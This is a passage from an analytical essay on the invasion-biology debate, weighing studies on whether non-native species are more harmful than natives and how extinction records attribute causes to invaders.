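In the other two letters, Andrei Alyokhin argued that bias against non-native species has a sound scientific basis, while Julie Lockwood, Martha Hoopes and Michael Marchetti defended the field's record. They wrote that invasion ecologists generally think only a very small fraction of non-native species harm their new ecosystems. They said this view goes back to at least 1986 and was mainstream in the same period that Davis and his co-authors described as the low point of ecological nativism.

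### Two counts from the Galápagos

Both sides cited the Galápagos Islands as evidence about eradication. Davis and his co-authors wrote that only four of 30 planned plant eradications there had succeeded. Simberloff answered that eradicating 27 invasive species from the islands had helped native species found nowhere else.

These numbers don't contradict each other. The critics counted projects to eradicate plants since 1996, 13 percent of which succeeded. Simberloff counted species of any kind, and didn't say when people removed them or how many other attempts had failed. If the critics' four plants are among his 27 species, the rest could be animals or plants from earlier projects. Plants can be especially hard to eradicate because many leave seeds in the soil that sprout years after the last visible plant has gone.

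Simberloff's figure shows, as he intended, that eradication is sometimes possible. The critics argued that managers often spend money on eradications that fail, and only a success rate can test that claim. For plants in the Galápagos, the critics' number is more informative, but it is little help in estimating the chances of removing goats or rats.

### Were the critics attacking a straw man?

The critics had attributed a sweeping attitude to the field. ASU News described the 2011 essay as a call to end "the bias against non-native species" and as a rejection of the assumption that introduced species have only harmful effects. Lockwood and her colleagues' letter is good evidence that this attitude was not the field's official view. A commenter on Gill's post also wrote that the belief in good natives and bad non-natives was uncommon among professionals who manage invasive species, and that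 a species' origin was only one of many factors in risk assessments. Gill disagreed, noting that several people who signed the critics' essay had worked in policy or management and were worried enough about the attitude to add their names.

Alyokhin's letter makes the straw-man reply look weaker. On the same page where Simberloff denied that ecologists oppose non-native species as such, Alyokhin defended a bias against them and claimed that their establishment "inevitably decreases global diversity". His claim covers every established non-native species. In Young and Larson's survey, 37 percent of invasion biologists called exotic species an undesirable part of the environment, which suggests that others shared his view.

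Critics have also misread texts. Cassini reports that Simberloff and colleagues, in their 2013 review, proposed that people must assume exotic species are always dangerous. Simberloff and colleagues actually wrote that species are neither good nor bad. They reported that only 11 percent of more than 10,000 non-native populations in Europe were known to have a measurable ecological impact, although they thought the true figure was higher. They also defined "impact" as any significant change, whether or not people would mind it, so the 11 percent isn't a count of harmful populations.

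Cassini's reading has some basis. The review recommends great caution about proposed introductions, partly because some populations stay harmless for a long time before they spread. Simberloff and colleagues describe invasion scientists as having become "increasingly predisposed against non-natives", though they attribute this to the higher probability of harm and not to foreignness. They admit that their approach gives people a reason to kill animals for harm they might do. So they do presume that a new arrival is risky, but they needn't believe that every new arrival will do harm, and Cassini blurs that difference by writing "always dangerous".

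The field has since become less willing to say that harm is rare. In 2024, Pereyra and colleagues accused invasion biologists of regarding all introduced species as invasive. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science*, replied that researchers had at first believed that very few non-native species cause problems and had gradually concluded that substantial numbers do. They now reject the old estimate that 1 percent of non-native species become pests, which is the tens rule applied to all introductions rather than only to established species. For vertebrates they mention a rough estimate of 50 percent. Lockwood, a co-author, had therefore moved some way from the "very small fraction" of her 2011 letter. They also acknowledge that nobody has assessed most non-native species for any kind of impact, which makes the harmful fraction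 hard to estimate.

Simberloff and colleagues summarize the prevailing view as that non-native species are not all harmful but are all, to some extent, potentially harmful. In *Logical fallacies and invasion biology*, Guiaşu and Tindale are suspicious of this sort of distinction, arguing that invasion biologists say they oppose only damaging species and then demand proof that the others are safe. They discuss a proposal by Ruesink and colleagues to keep foreign species out of the United States until they are known to be safe. Because Ruesink and colleagues also wrote that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of every introduction, Guiaşu and Tindale conclude that no species could ever pass. That follows if knowing means being certain. A regulator could instead admit species whose estimated risk is below some threshold, but someone would have to set that threshold.

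The straw-man reply therefore works against critics who claim that all invasion biologists think every introduced species is harmful, but not against Guiaşu and Tindale, who object to the burden of proof. Frank and colleagues accused Guiaşu and Tindale of cherry-picking evidence and building "straw people" of their own. Guiaşu and Tindale (2023) rejected the accusation in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*.

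### From the field guide to the present

Richardson and Ricciardi called their 2013 editorial a "field guide" to misleading criticisms. They sorted the criticisms into six kinds: that modern invasions are nothing new, that researchers exaggerate the impacts, that introductions raise biodiversity, that researchers understate the benefits, that the field is xenophobic, and that a species' origin is irrelevant to its impact. They briefly rebutted each and suspected that many critics were writing about a caricature of the discipline.

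They also explained why managers can't simply leave apparently harmless species alone. Researchers haven't studied most invasions, a species that is harmless in one region may be disruptive in another, subtle effects can add up to large changes, and some species become damaging only when it's too late to remove them. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* says the editorial's table of criticisms looks even-handed but isn't. The rebuttals are longer than the criticisms, and some rest on very short opinion pieces with no new data, including Simberloff's 2011 letter. The complaint about the table is fair, but Richardson and Ricciardi also cite comparative studies, which a reader can't dismiss on those grounds.

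Simberloff and Vitule (2014), in *A call for an end to calls for the end of invasion biology*, argued against Valéry and colleagues and others who wanted to dissolve the field. They granted that some invasions resemble ecological succession, the gradual replacement of one set of species by another after a disturbance, but said that many do not. They also granted that some native species behave like invaders, particularly after people have altered a place. Oregon's juniper would be an example. But they held that harm is still more likely and worse with non-native species, which justifies a separate field. They did not think this field keeps native species from being studied. They thought it very risky to manage species only by the impacts visible today, because impacts change with the surroundings. They answered those who called efforts against invasions futile by pointing to a growing number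 of successes in controlling invaders and restoring ecosystems.

In more recent papers, invasion biologists are just as worried about introductions but more careful about impacts. In *Four priority areas to advance invasion science*, Ricciardi, Iacarella and colleagues (2021) call the rates of introduction and spread unprecedented and say that border controls are failing to keep up with globalization. In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) count negative, neutral and positive changes as impacts, and accept that deciding which impacts are significant is subjective. One of their examples is two non-native fish, the dusky and marbled spinefoots, which have turned Mediterranean algal forests into bare rock but also provide the most valuable catch in Cyprus.

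Davis and his co-authors could have agreed with much of this. But Haubrock and colleagues describe the impacts of invasions overall as "ubiquitous, and detrimental", and they want governments to act in advance instead of reacting to one species at a time. In 2011 the critics also wanted governments to keep potentially harmful species out. The practical disagreement is mostly about species that have already arrived and that nobody has yet shown to be harmful.

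## Whether non-native origin predicts harm

When a species has just arrived, ecologists may know little about it except that it is non-native. Researchers have tested whether non-native origin helps predict harm and got conflicting results, partly because they asked different questions.

We need to ask separately whether non-native species become pests more often, whether they do more damage once they are abundant, and whether their origin adds anything once their traits are known. Suppose a region has 1,000 native plant species and 100 established non-native ones, and five of each become pests. A non-native species there is ten times as likely to become a pest, but the five non-native pests may do no more damage than the five native ones. An ecologist who already knows how fast a plant grows and what it has done elsewhere may also learn nothing more from its origin.

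### How often species become pests

In *The natives are restless, but not often and mostly when disturbed*, Simberloff, Souza and colleagues (2012) compared native and non-native plants in the United States. They searched 40 journals for papers that described a plant as invading, encroaching or expanding its range. They counted a species only if someone had described an effect, such as the loss of a native plant, but they didn't require data to support the description. They found 53 native species and 323 non-native ones, and rounded the non-native count up to 350 after checking other lists.

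More than six times as many non-native plant species as native ones were invasive, but the difference in rates is much larger. The country has over 18,100 native plant species and, by a generous estimate, fewer than 3,000 non-native ones that survive without human help. So at least 12 percent of the established non-native species were invasive, against less than 0.3 percent of the native ones, a fortyfold difference. Valéry and colleagues have called native species that rapidly become dominant "numerous". The 53 invasive native plants are a fair number of examples but a tiny share of the country's native species.

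The 12 percent is higher than the base rate for introductions, the share of all introduced species that turn out harmful, because Simberloff and colleagues left out crops and garden plants that depend on people. Leaving them out makes the comparison with native plants fairer, but a border inspector would also need to count introduced plants that fail to establish in the wild.

Simberloff and colleagues also found that 74 to 79 percent of the native plant invaders had spread because people changed their surroundings, most often by suppressing fires. This seems to distinguish them from non-native plants, 118 of which invade undisturbed American forests. However, an earlier review that they cite found disturbance in about two-thirds of non-native plant invasions, so the contrast may be modest. They also say that reports of native invasions are almost all local, whereas kudzu, an Asian vine,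 covers about 3 million hectares. But western juniper, a native tree, covers a comparable 2.2 million hectares in eastern Oregon.

A bigger problem is that they counted plants that researchers perceived as invasive. If ecologists call a foreign plant invasive more readily than a native one, lists of invasive plants will contain too many foreign species, and nobody can use them to test whether foreign species are worse. Simberloff and colleagues reply that researchers hadn't neglected the natives, because searches for native and non-native invaders returned similar numbers of papers, 711 and 825. But only 68 of the 711 papers described a native plant as invasive, while 538 of the 825 were relevant, so the totals are weak evidence of how hard anyone had looked for harm by native plants.

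Even so, only an enormous bias could explain the whole difference. For native plants to match the non-native rate, researchers would have had to overlook about 2,000 harmful native species, or most of the 350 non-native species counted as harmful would have to be harmless. The figure of forty may well be too high, but it's hard to believe that non-native plants are no more likely than native ones to be harmful.

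In 2014, Ahdia Hassan and Anthony Ricciardi tried to reduce this bias by identifying pests before checking where they came from. They searched papers from 1900 to 2010 for freshwater plants, fish and other animals that had harmed industry or human health or interfered with activities such as boating. They did not count the cost of controlling a species as damage. In North America and Europe, 5.3 percent of non-native freshwater species were pests, compared with 0.9 percent of native ones.

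Hassan and Ricciardi also compared non-native species from other continents with those that people had moved within a continent. In North America, their counts give pest rates of about 9 percent for species from other continents, 1.6 percent for species moved within the continent and 0.7 percent for natives. This fits the idea that species cause more trouble when they share less history with the species already there. In Europe, though, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of non-native species.

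The overall average combines very different results for plants and animals. By these counts, water plants from another continent were about three times as likely as native ones to be pests, while animals from another continent were more than twenty times as likely. Native water plants often become a nuisance when people pollute the water with nutrients or change the land around it, but native fish were almost never listed as pests.

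Hassan and Ricciardi's method did not remove the bias completely. Their search terms included "inva*", which picks up "invasive" and "invader", words that biologists use mostly for foreign species. They also counted a species as benign if they found no report of damage, so a native pest that nobody had written about counted as harmless. Biologists may also overlook a foreign species until it causes trouble, which would inflate the non-native rate. To limit this problem, they kept to conspicuous groups that biologists know well, and they argue that engineers study any species that clogs pipes, whatever its origin.

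### Comparing the traits of plants

Critics often point to evidence that native and non-native plants spread in much the same way. In 1995 Thompson and colleagues counted about 160 native and 30 non-native plant species that had recently expanded their ranges in the Netherlands. Simberloff and colleagues later calculated that this was 13 to 16 percent of native species and 6 to 14 percent of non-native ones. The estimates are wide because it is unclear whether people introduced about 250 of the species before 1500. Simberloff and colleagues acknowledge that the figures show "little if any difference".

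But the Dutch count measures spread, which Ricciardi and Cohen found to be a poor predictor of harm. The Dutch and American results can both be right, because native plants might expand as often as non-native ones and still cause fewer problems.

Comparisons of traits have a related weakness if they include only plants that are spreading. Finding that the native and foreign plants in such a study grow equally fast would show that successful spreaders resemble one another, as Valéry and colleagues' fire ants would suggest. It wouldn't show whether a foreign plant is more likely than a native one to become a successful spreader, because the study left out the plants that failed to spread.

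Researchers make the opposite mistake when they compare the worst invaders with ordinary native species. Even if foreign and native plants had exactly the same range of effects, the most troublesome tenth of the foreign plants would look much worse on average than a random sample of the natives. For example, one group of researchers pooled studies of how plants respond to changing conditions and found that invasive plants gained far more than natives from extra light and nutrients. That helps explain why invasive plants succeed, but we can infer little from it about the foreign plants that didn't become invasive.

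The fairest comparison would measure the traits and effects of every established species in a region, native and non-native. Sagoff proposed something close to this in 2005, and it would be very expensive. On present evidence, non-native plants more often have a reputation for causing trouble, but, as Simberloff conceded in a 2013 review, ecologists can't point to traits that consistently distinguish them from native plants.

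### Predators and plant-eaters

Field experiments can measure damage without relying on a list of pests. In 2007 Pälvi Salo and colleagues pooled 80 experiments in which researchers changed the number of predatory mammals or birds in an area and recorded what happened to their vertebrate prey. Non-native predators had twice the effect of native ones.

Much of the difference came from Australia, which supplied half the records and had few large native carnivorous mammals. *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators* (2007), a University of New South Wales press release, cites the bettong, a small marsupial. By the 1970s, foxes had reduced its mainland populations to a few pockets of forest in Western Australia. After an intensive fox-control programme, bettong numbers rose more than twentyfold. The release also claims that no native predator has ever had such an effect on its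 prey, but Salo and colleagues' average cannot support so broad a claim.

Australia's history is so unusual that it's hard to know how far the doubling applies elsewhere. For the United Kingdom, *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance* finds only "some support" for a greater effect of non-native predators. It also warns that the data all come from projects to manage game or conserve prey, and include very few studies of abundant native predators such as foxes.

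Salo and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that foreign predators had their largest effects on mainlands rather than islands. The environmental news site Mongabay quotes their explanation in *Invasive predators more harmful to biodiversity than native predators* (2007). Australia is so large that some prey that might have died out on a smaller island survived in refuges, but these refuges are themselves like islands and leave the prey very vulnerable. This suggests that the experiments miss some of the harm on islands, because nobody can test how a predator affects a bird it has already exterminated. The islands with the worst losses may therefore show only moderate effects today.

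Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, cast a wider net. They searched papers from 2010 and 2011 and kept 62 that measured how predators or plant-eaters affected native species, on land, in fresh water or in the sea. From these they calculated 73 average effects, using the formula

R = ln(abundance with the consumer ÷ abundance without it)

If R is 0, the consumer makes no difference, and the more negative R is, the greater the loss. Non-native consumers had 2.4 times the average effect of native ones. On continents, average R was –0.895 for non-native consumers and –0.315 for native ones, which corresponds to losses of roughly 59 and 27 percent. Islands and fresh waters did not differ significantly from continents and seas, which goes against the common view that non-native species are mainly a problem for islands.

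The comparison between native and non-native consumers is weak because researchers measured both in the same place in only three studies. Otherwise, the comparison might be between a non-native rat in one country and a native snail in another, and vertebrates made up a much larger share of the non-native group than of the native one. The comparison between environments is even weaker, because the data included only four average effects of native consumers in fresh water and three of non-native consumers in the sea.

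When Paolucci and colleagues included only experiments, the average effect of non-native consumers was still almost double that of native ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. If origin made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. There were too few experiments for this result to confirm the effect or count much against it.

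They also considered whether researchers choose to study the worst non-native consumers. They answer that researchers also choose native consumers that they suspect of having an unusually large influence on their surroundings. That may be true, but they didn't measure how strong this selection is in either group, and the size of the gap between the groups depends on it.

### Large plant-eating mammals

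The best evidence against an effect of origin comes from large plant-eating mammals, such as deer, horses, pigs and buffalo. *Functional traits—not nativeness—shape the effects of large mammalian herbivores on plant communities* (Lundgren, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 3,995 measurements from 221 studies of such mammals weighing at least 45 kilograms. Each study compared neighbouring areas with more and fewer of these animals, for example on either side of a fence. The data covered 110 native and 20 introduced species.

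Lundgren and colleagues found that native and introduced herbivores had similar effects on the abundance and diversity of native plants. The result held for species that researchers had studied both where they were native and where people had introduced them, which avoids comparing different kinds of animals. The study also directly tested invasion biologists' main argument, that herbivores do more damage to plants with which they share no evolutionary history, and found no sign that they do.

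They then tested 24 other factors, and how an animal feeds best explained its effect on plant diversity. Animals with narrow muzzles can pick out the plants they like, and herds of these selective feeders tended to reduce diversity. Bison and buffalo have wide muzzles and have to eat whatever is most abundant, which leaves more room for less competitive plants. Larger animals also tended to be better for diversity. Testing 24 factors should produce about one significant result by chance. The muzzle result is too strong to dismiss as chance (P = 0.0002), but the body size result could be a fluke (P = 0.02). Knowing whether an animal was native did not improve the predictions, whether or not they included these traits.

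Lundgren and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured small plots, which would miss past losses such as a rare island plant that goats wiped out long ago. They did not look at soils, other animals, or subtler changes in which plants were present. Only three of the species they studied were on a well-known list of the world's worst invaders. They also allow that non-native specialists and island predators may differ from native species in their effects, so their findings don't contradict those of Salo and colleagues.

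Another limit, more important for managers, is that the choice on an island that has never had large herbivores is between goats and no goats, not between introduced goats and native ones. Lundgren and colleagues found that both native and introduced herbivores reduced the abundance of native plants, so an introduced herbivore could behave exactly like a native one and still cause a large loss of native plants on such an island.

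Researchers still disagree about whether such losses count as harm. In 2025, Bescond-Michel, Bacher and Vimercati concluded that introduced large herbivores do more harm than good to native species. According to the University of Fribourg, they want ecologists to reconsider the case for introducing non-native animals to restore wild ecosystems or to save species from climate change. Vimercati warned that an endangered species might become invasive where it is introduced.

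Trepel, Buitenwerf and colleagues, including Lundgren, replied in *Reevaluating introduced herbivores in conservation* (2026) that this conclusion needs a comparison with native herbivores. Bescond-Michel and colleagues had used the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), a scale adopted by the IUCN that ranks non-native species by their worst recorded harm to native ones. Trepel and colleagues object that this scale counts an animal as harmful simply for eating, so a native deer would also count as harmful if it were scored. They add that if researchers mostly report the bad effects of non-native species, a summary of their reports will find mostly bad effects.

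One of Trepel and colleagues' examples doesn't quite work. They write that native giraffes can wipe out tree species locally in South Africa, but the paper they cite is titled "Introduction of giraffe changes acacia distribution in a South African savanna". Giraffes are native to the country, but people seem to have introduced these ones to the area they damaged. If so, the example supports caution about moving herbivores at least as much as it supports ignoring their origin.

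I read the two sides' results as compatible because they answer different questions. Bescond-Michel and colleagues compared the harms and benefits of introduced herbivores, which someone who wants to release bison needs to know. They didn't show that these herbivores do harm because they are non-native, and Trepel and colleagues are right that showing this requires a comparison with native herbivores.

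### Prey that have met a similar predator

Origin seems to matter most when a predator is unlike anything its prey have encountered. *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* pools experiments on whether snails and bivalves (such as mussels and clams) adjust when they detect a predator. They responded about four times as strongly to native predators as to non-native ones. The non-native group included only two crabs and a starfish, so the result may not hold for all predators.

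Origin may also help predict harm in fresh water. Lakes and rivers have exchanged fewer species over their history than continents and seas have, so their animals may have less experience of unfamiliar predators. In 2025, researchers pooled measurements of maximum feeding rates and found that non-native species tended to exceed native ones by a wider margin in fresh water than on land or in the sea, though they wanted more data from the latter two. They were trying to explain how successful invaders deplete their food, so the comparison may again leave out failed introductions.

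Past experience can protect prey from a non-native predator. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes an island where lizards called skinks avoided non-native black rats. The Pacific rat, also non-native, had lived on the island for about 3,000 years, and the skinks may have learned or evolved to avoid rats in general. Because both rats were non-native, an ecologist could not have predicted from that label alone that the skinks were prepared for black rats.

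The label can also make a native predator seem less harmful than it is. Prey can lose the ability to recognize a predator after only 130 years without it, though they can regain it within a generation of the predator's return. When a native predator returns after a long absence, its prey may therefore be as unprepared at first as they would be for a foreign one. For predators, an ecologist would do better to ask which ones the local animals have lived with, and to rely on origin only when that isn't known.

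## Extinctions and counts of species

Extinction is permanent, and even Sagoff accepts that society regards it as harm, so both sides have looked for evidence in the record of extinctions. They have drawn opposite conclusions, at one point from the same database, because researchers don't know what caused many extinctions and have to decide how to treat those cases.

### The second-greatest threat

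Many papers on invasions begin with the claim that non-native species are the second-greatest threat to biodiversity, after habitat loss. The usual source is *Quantifying Threats to Imperiled Species in the United States*, by Wilcove, Rothstein and colleagues (1998). They listed 2,490 imperiled plants and animals in the United States, found information on threats for 1,880 of them, and noted which of five threats affected each. Habitat loss affected 85 percent, non-native species 49 percent, pollution 24 percent, overexploitation (such as hunting and collecting) 17 percent, and disease 3 percent. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because many species faced several threats.

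The information came mostly from government notices and specialists. Wilcove and colleagues warned that it usually rested on the judgement of experts who might have had no experiments or even measurements to go on. Their study also didn't separate major threats from minor ones, so a shrub that goats were eating to extinction counted the same as one with a few foreign weeds nearby.

Wilcove and colleagues' comparisons with earlier work suggest that the ranking of non-native species depends on whether a study counts every threat or only the main one. Schemske and colleagues looked for the main threat to each of 98 endangered American plants and named non-native species for only 6 percent. Wilcove and colleagues, who counted every threat, got 57 percent for plants. A worldwide survey of 1,111 bird species that also looked for the main threat ranked non-native species fourth, behind habitat loss,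 small ranges or populations, and hunting.

Hawaii also had a large effect on the result. It accounted for 42 of the 98 birds and 414 of the 1,055 plants, and non-native species threatened nearly all of them (98 and 99 percent). On the mainland, non-native species threatened 48 percent of the birds and 30 percent of the plants. These percentages imply that Hawaiian birds and plants made up almost half of all the species that Wilcove and colleagues counted as threatened by non-native species. Without the Hawaiian birds and plants, non-native species would affect about 33 percent of the remaining species and pollution about 32 percent, so the two would nearly tie for second place. The second-place ranking of non-native species on the American list is therefore weak evidence about countries that have nothing like Hawaii.

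Popular accounts of the study soon dropped the caveats. *From The Ecological X-Files*, a press release from Wilcove's employer, the American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund, advertised "Proof That Aliens Are Destroying Endangered Species". Two years later, the education website ActionBioscience (2000) said that 49 percent of the 1,880 species were endangered "because of" introduced species, though Wilcove and colleagues had found only that non-native species were one of the threats to that 49 percent.

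*Ecologists, Environmentalists, Experts, and the Invasion of the 'Second Greatest Threat'* (Chew 2015) traces the claim further back, to its first appearance in Edward O. Wilson's book *The Diversity of Life* (1992). Wilson had relied on three related publications about North American freshwater fish and extended their result to the whole planet. According to Chew, Wilson's claim inspired the 1998 paper, which then served as the basis for thousands of others. He calls this confirmation bias, because conservationists accepted a weak claim that matched what they already feared. He also distrusts the fish data, and in a passage that Cassini quotes, he says they mainly recorded what a group of "self-identified, self-selected experts believed".

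Chew's history explains how the claim went beyond its evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and Wilcove and colleagues had looked at many species besides fish. It may not matter much which threat ranks second. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, argue that such rankings do little to help conservation and might mislead policymakers. Knowing that habitat loss ranks first worldwide doesn't help a manager deal with rats on an island.

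### One database, two headlines

Wilcove and colleagues (1998) counted 930 American species as threatened by non-native species, most of which still exist. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, asked how well the evidence linked non-native species to extinction itself. They started by reanalysing the 930 threatened species and found that each faced 2.5 kinds of threat on average. Only 4 percent of the 602 plants faced competition from non-native plants but no threat from animals such as pigs and cattle or from direct habitat damage. Where these threats overlapped, non-native weeds might have been pushing out the native plants, or they might have been growing where pigs had already torn up the ground. Gurevitch and Padilla wrote that a non-native species could be anything from "merely the bouquet at the funeral" to the main cause of a decline.

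The best example offered by critics of invasion biology is Lake Victoria, where people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator, in the 1960s. Ecologists often blame it for the loss of the lake's cichlids, a varied group of small native fish. But the cichlids probably began to decline in the 1920s, when railways and erosion damaged the shore, and later pollution used up the oxygen and killed fish. Removing every perch wouldn't repair the shore or clean the water. The perch may still have eaten many of the cichlids that were left when it arrived.

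Gurevitch and Padilla then checked the Red List, the IUCN's global database of species and their extinction risk. It listed non-native species as a cause for fewer than 2 percent of the 762 species that people had driven extinct in the past few hundred years.

A few months later, Clavero and García-Berthou (2005), in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, objected that this number was misleading. Gurevitch and Padilla had used the database's standard classification of threats, which assessors had filled in for only 39 of the 762 extinct species. The classification gave no cause for any of the 129 extinct birds in the database, though some of their extinctions are among the best documented. Causes were often given elsewhere in a species' entry. According to its entry, the robust white-eye, a bird of Lord Howe Island, near Australia, "plummeted to extinction" after black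 rats arrived.

Clavero and García-Berthou read the entries for 680 extinct animals and could find causes of extinction for 170. Invasive species were among the causes for 91 of the 170, and the only cause for 34.

We can calculate the share of extinctions involving invaders in two ways:

91 ÷ 680 = 13 percent of all the extinct animals

91 ÷ 170 = 54 percent of those with a known cause

If we estimate the true share at 13 percent, we assume that invaders contributed to none of the 510 unexplained extinctions. If we estimate it at 54 percent, we assume that they contributed to the unexplained extinctions as often as to the explained ones. The records are consistent with any share from 13 percent to 88 percent, which would be the share if invaders had contributed to every unexplained extinction.

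The first assumption is harder to defend. Gurevitch and Padilla wrote that little is known about why most extinct species died out, yet they reached their figure of under 2 percent by counting every extinction without a listed cause as one that invaders didn't cause. Dividing their ten cases by the 39 species with a classified threat gives 26 percent. But the second assumption could also be wrong. Residents of Lord Howe could see that rats had arrived and birds were disappearing, while nobody may have noticed an insect dying out when a forest was cleared. If extinctions caused by invaders are more likely to have a known cause, 54 percent is too high. It could also be too low, because rats reached some islands before anyone was recording the birds.

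The same gaps affect Gurevitch and Padilla's figures for living species. They report that the database listed non-native species as a threat to 6 percent of its 18,318 species, and habitat loss as a threat to 33 percent. Habitat loss probably affected more than a third of them, so many entries were probably incomplete. The ratio between the two percentages is more informative, because missing entries would lower both. Habitat loss affected more than five times as many species as non-native species did worldwide, but less than twice as many in the American data. The global ratio also depends on not counting livestock as invaders. Gurevitch and Padilla excluded livestock because people control their numbers and movements, but found that livestock harmed far more plant species than wild non-native competitors and plant-eaters did.

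### Contributing cause and sole cause

As the IUCN added to the Red List, non-native species appeared among the causes of more extinctions. *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions* (Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn, 2016) looked at plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals that had died out since 1500. Non-native species were the second most common threat associated with extinction across these groups, and the most common for vertebrates.

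Blackburn, Céline Bellard and Anthony Ricciardi (2019) included more groups, such as spiders and millipedes, and non-native species now ranked first among causes of extinction. For the groups in the earlier study, apart from birds, the share of extinctions attributed to non-native species had fallen as the data improved, so the new ranking doesn't mean they had become more destructive in three years.

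The 2019 paper was mainly a reply to critics such as Sagoff, Davis and the journalist Fred Pearce, whose book *The New Wild* (2015) it cites for the view that people exaggerate the impacts of non-native species. It examines whether non-native species cause extinctions more often than native ones by splitting the Red List's single category for invasive and other problematic species by origin. Non-native species were among the listed causes for 300 of 935 extinct plants and animals, and native species for 28. Non-native species were the only listed cause for 126 extinctions. Native species were never the only listed cause, and in 19 of the 28 cases non-native species had also contributed.

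One of the native species was the purple sea urchin. After people hunted sea otters, which eat urchins, the urchins multiplied and destroyed most of the kelp that Steller's sea cow fed on. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* attributes the same extinction to people hunting the sea cows themselves. On either account, the urchins would have done little harm without human hunters.

These are still expert judgements, and experts may judge native species more leniently. If a native hawk eats some of the last birds of a species, an assessor may consider that normal and not list the hawk as a cause. Blackburn and his co-authors tried to be cautious by counting species of unknown origin as native, but this added only three cases. For leniency to account for the whole difference, though, assessors would have had to overlook native species in more than 270 extinctions. One reason to expect a difference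 is that any bird that couldn't survive alongside its native predators would probably have died out long before anyone kept records.

The paper leaves out the 461 extinctions without a listed cause only in passing, and says that doing so would roughly double the percentages. The choice of denominator therefore affects this paper as much as the exchange of 2004 and 2005:

| Study | Extinctions with non-native species as a cause | Share of all extinctions | Share of those with a known cause | Sole cause, as a share of all | Sole cause, as a share of those with a known cause |
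|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurevitch and Padilla | 10 of 762 | 1% | 26% | not reported | not reported |
| Clavero and García-Berthou | 91 of 680 | 13% | 54% | 5% | 20% |
| Blackburn and co-authors | 300 of 935 | 32% | 63% | 13% | 27% |

University College London, where Blackburn works, announced the result in *Alien species are primary cause of recent global extinctions* (2019). The paper showed that non-native species are listed as a cause of extinction more often than anything else. It did not show that they were the most important cause of most extinctions, as "primary cause" could suggest.

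In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments, estimated that invasive species contributed to 60 percent of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver in 16 percent (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023, *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*). The 60 percent is close to Blackburn's 63 percent and almost twice his 32 percent, so it probably refers to extinctions with a known cause. IPBES's factsheet *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* rates the evidence for it as "established but incomplete". The headline of IPBES's *Media Release* (2023) made the stronger claim that invasive species played a "key role" in 60 percent of extinctions.

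IPBES lists invaders as the sole cause of 16 percent of extinctions and as at least a contributing cause of 60 percent, but neither figure measures how many species would have survived without them. Suppose hunters kill half the birds on an island and rats eat the eggs of the rest. If the birds could have survived either threat alone, keeping the rats out would have saved them, even though the rats weren't the sole cause. If the hunters would have killed all the birds anyway, the rats made no difference, but an assessor might still list them as a contributing cause. The share of extinctions that people could have prevented by keeping invaders out is therefore probably between 16 and 60 percent, a wide range even before allowing for mistakes in the records.

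### Islands, lakes and seas

According to Roy and colleagues, 90 percent of the global extinctions caused mainly by invasive species happened on islands. Critics have long made the same point. Cassini cites Davis and the biogeographer John Briggs for the view that the great majority of extinctions from introductions were on islands or in other confined habitats. Both sides accept this pattern but disagree about its implications. A government on a continent has less reason to expect an introduced species to cause a global extinction, though it may still face local ones. IPBES counts 1,215 documented local extinctions, in which a species disappears from one area but survives elsewhere.

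*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* counts 152 bird species and subspecies whose extinction since 1500 involved invasive species. Predation was a factor for 117 of them, damage to habitat for 31, disease for 29 and competition for only 6. These counts support Sax's view that predators cause extinctions far more often than competitors do, and also show how serious an introduced disease can be. *The threat of invasive species to IUCN-listed critically endangered species* identifies a pathogen, the chytrid fungus, as the main invasive threat to critically endangered amphibians.

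A few species account for a large part of the total. People released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail, across the South Pacific to control the giant African snail, but it ate the native snails instead. Blackburn and his co-authors report that it is thought to have caused at least 134 extinctions by itself. Gurevitch and Padilla had already suggested that rats, pigs, snakes and a few other species might cause most of the extinction risk, and that managers should concentrate on these rather than on non-native species in general. The wolfsnail supports their argument, but it also supports concern about non-native species in general, because the people who released it expected it to be useful, and by the time its effects were obvious the native snails were disappearing.

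Fresh water is the main exception to the rule that continents are safer than islands. Clavero and García-Berthou cite a review in which invasive species contributed to 27 of 40 extinctions of North American fish. That review is a tally by experts, of the kind Chew distrusts, but lakes might resemble islands because fish can't leave when a new predator arrives.

In the sea, by contrast, Gurevitch and Padilla found only 21 recorded extinctions, none with invaders listed as a cause. Most happened before 1900, so they preceded many modern invasions. Marine species often have huge ranges and can recolonize places where they have died out. The threatened marine species affected by non-native species are mostly seabirds, which nest on land, where rats and cats can reach them.

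Non-native plants seem to be much less dangerous to native plants than non-native predators are to their prey. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) found no conclusive case in which non-native plants alone had driven a native plant extinct. They were one of several causes for five extinct plants on the Red List. Blackburn and his co-authors counted 39 plant extinctions that involved non-native species of any kind, so goats, pigs and other animals were probably responsible for most of them.

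Past extinctions may also exaggerate the threat to living species, because many of the island species that couldn't cope with rats and cats are already gone. According to the review of critically endangered species, invasive species threaten 14 percent of the birds, mammals and reptiles in that category worldwide, and 28 percent of those on islands. For birds alone, the figures are 25 and 47 percent. The problem is serious, especially for island birds, but these figures are a good deal lower than 60 percent.

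### More species in each place, fewer in the world

Critics often point out that introductions usually add more species to a region than they remove. This can be true of every region even while the world loses species.

Imagine a world with only two islands. Each has ten plant species, and they have none in common, so the world has 20. People carry five species from each island to the other, and all ten become established. Two of each island's other five native species then die out. Each island has gained five species and lost two, so it now has 13, but the world has only 16. The islands now have ten species in common.

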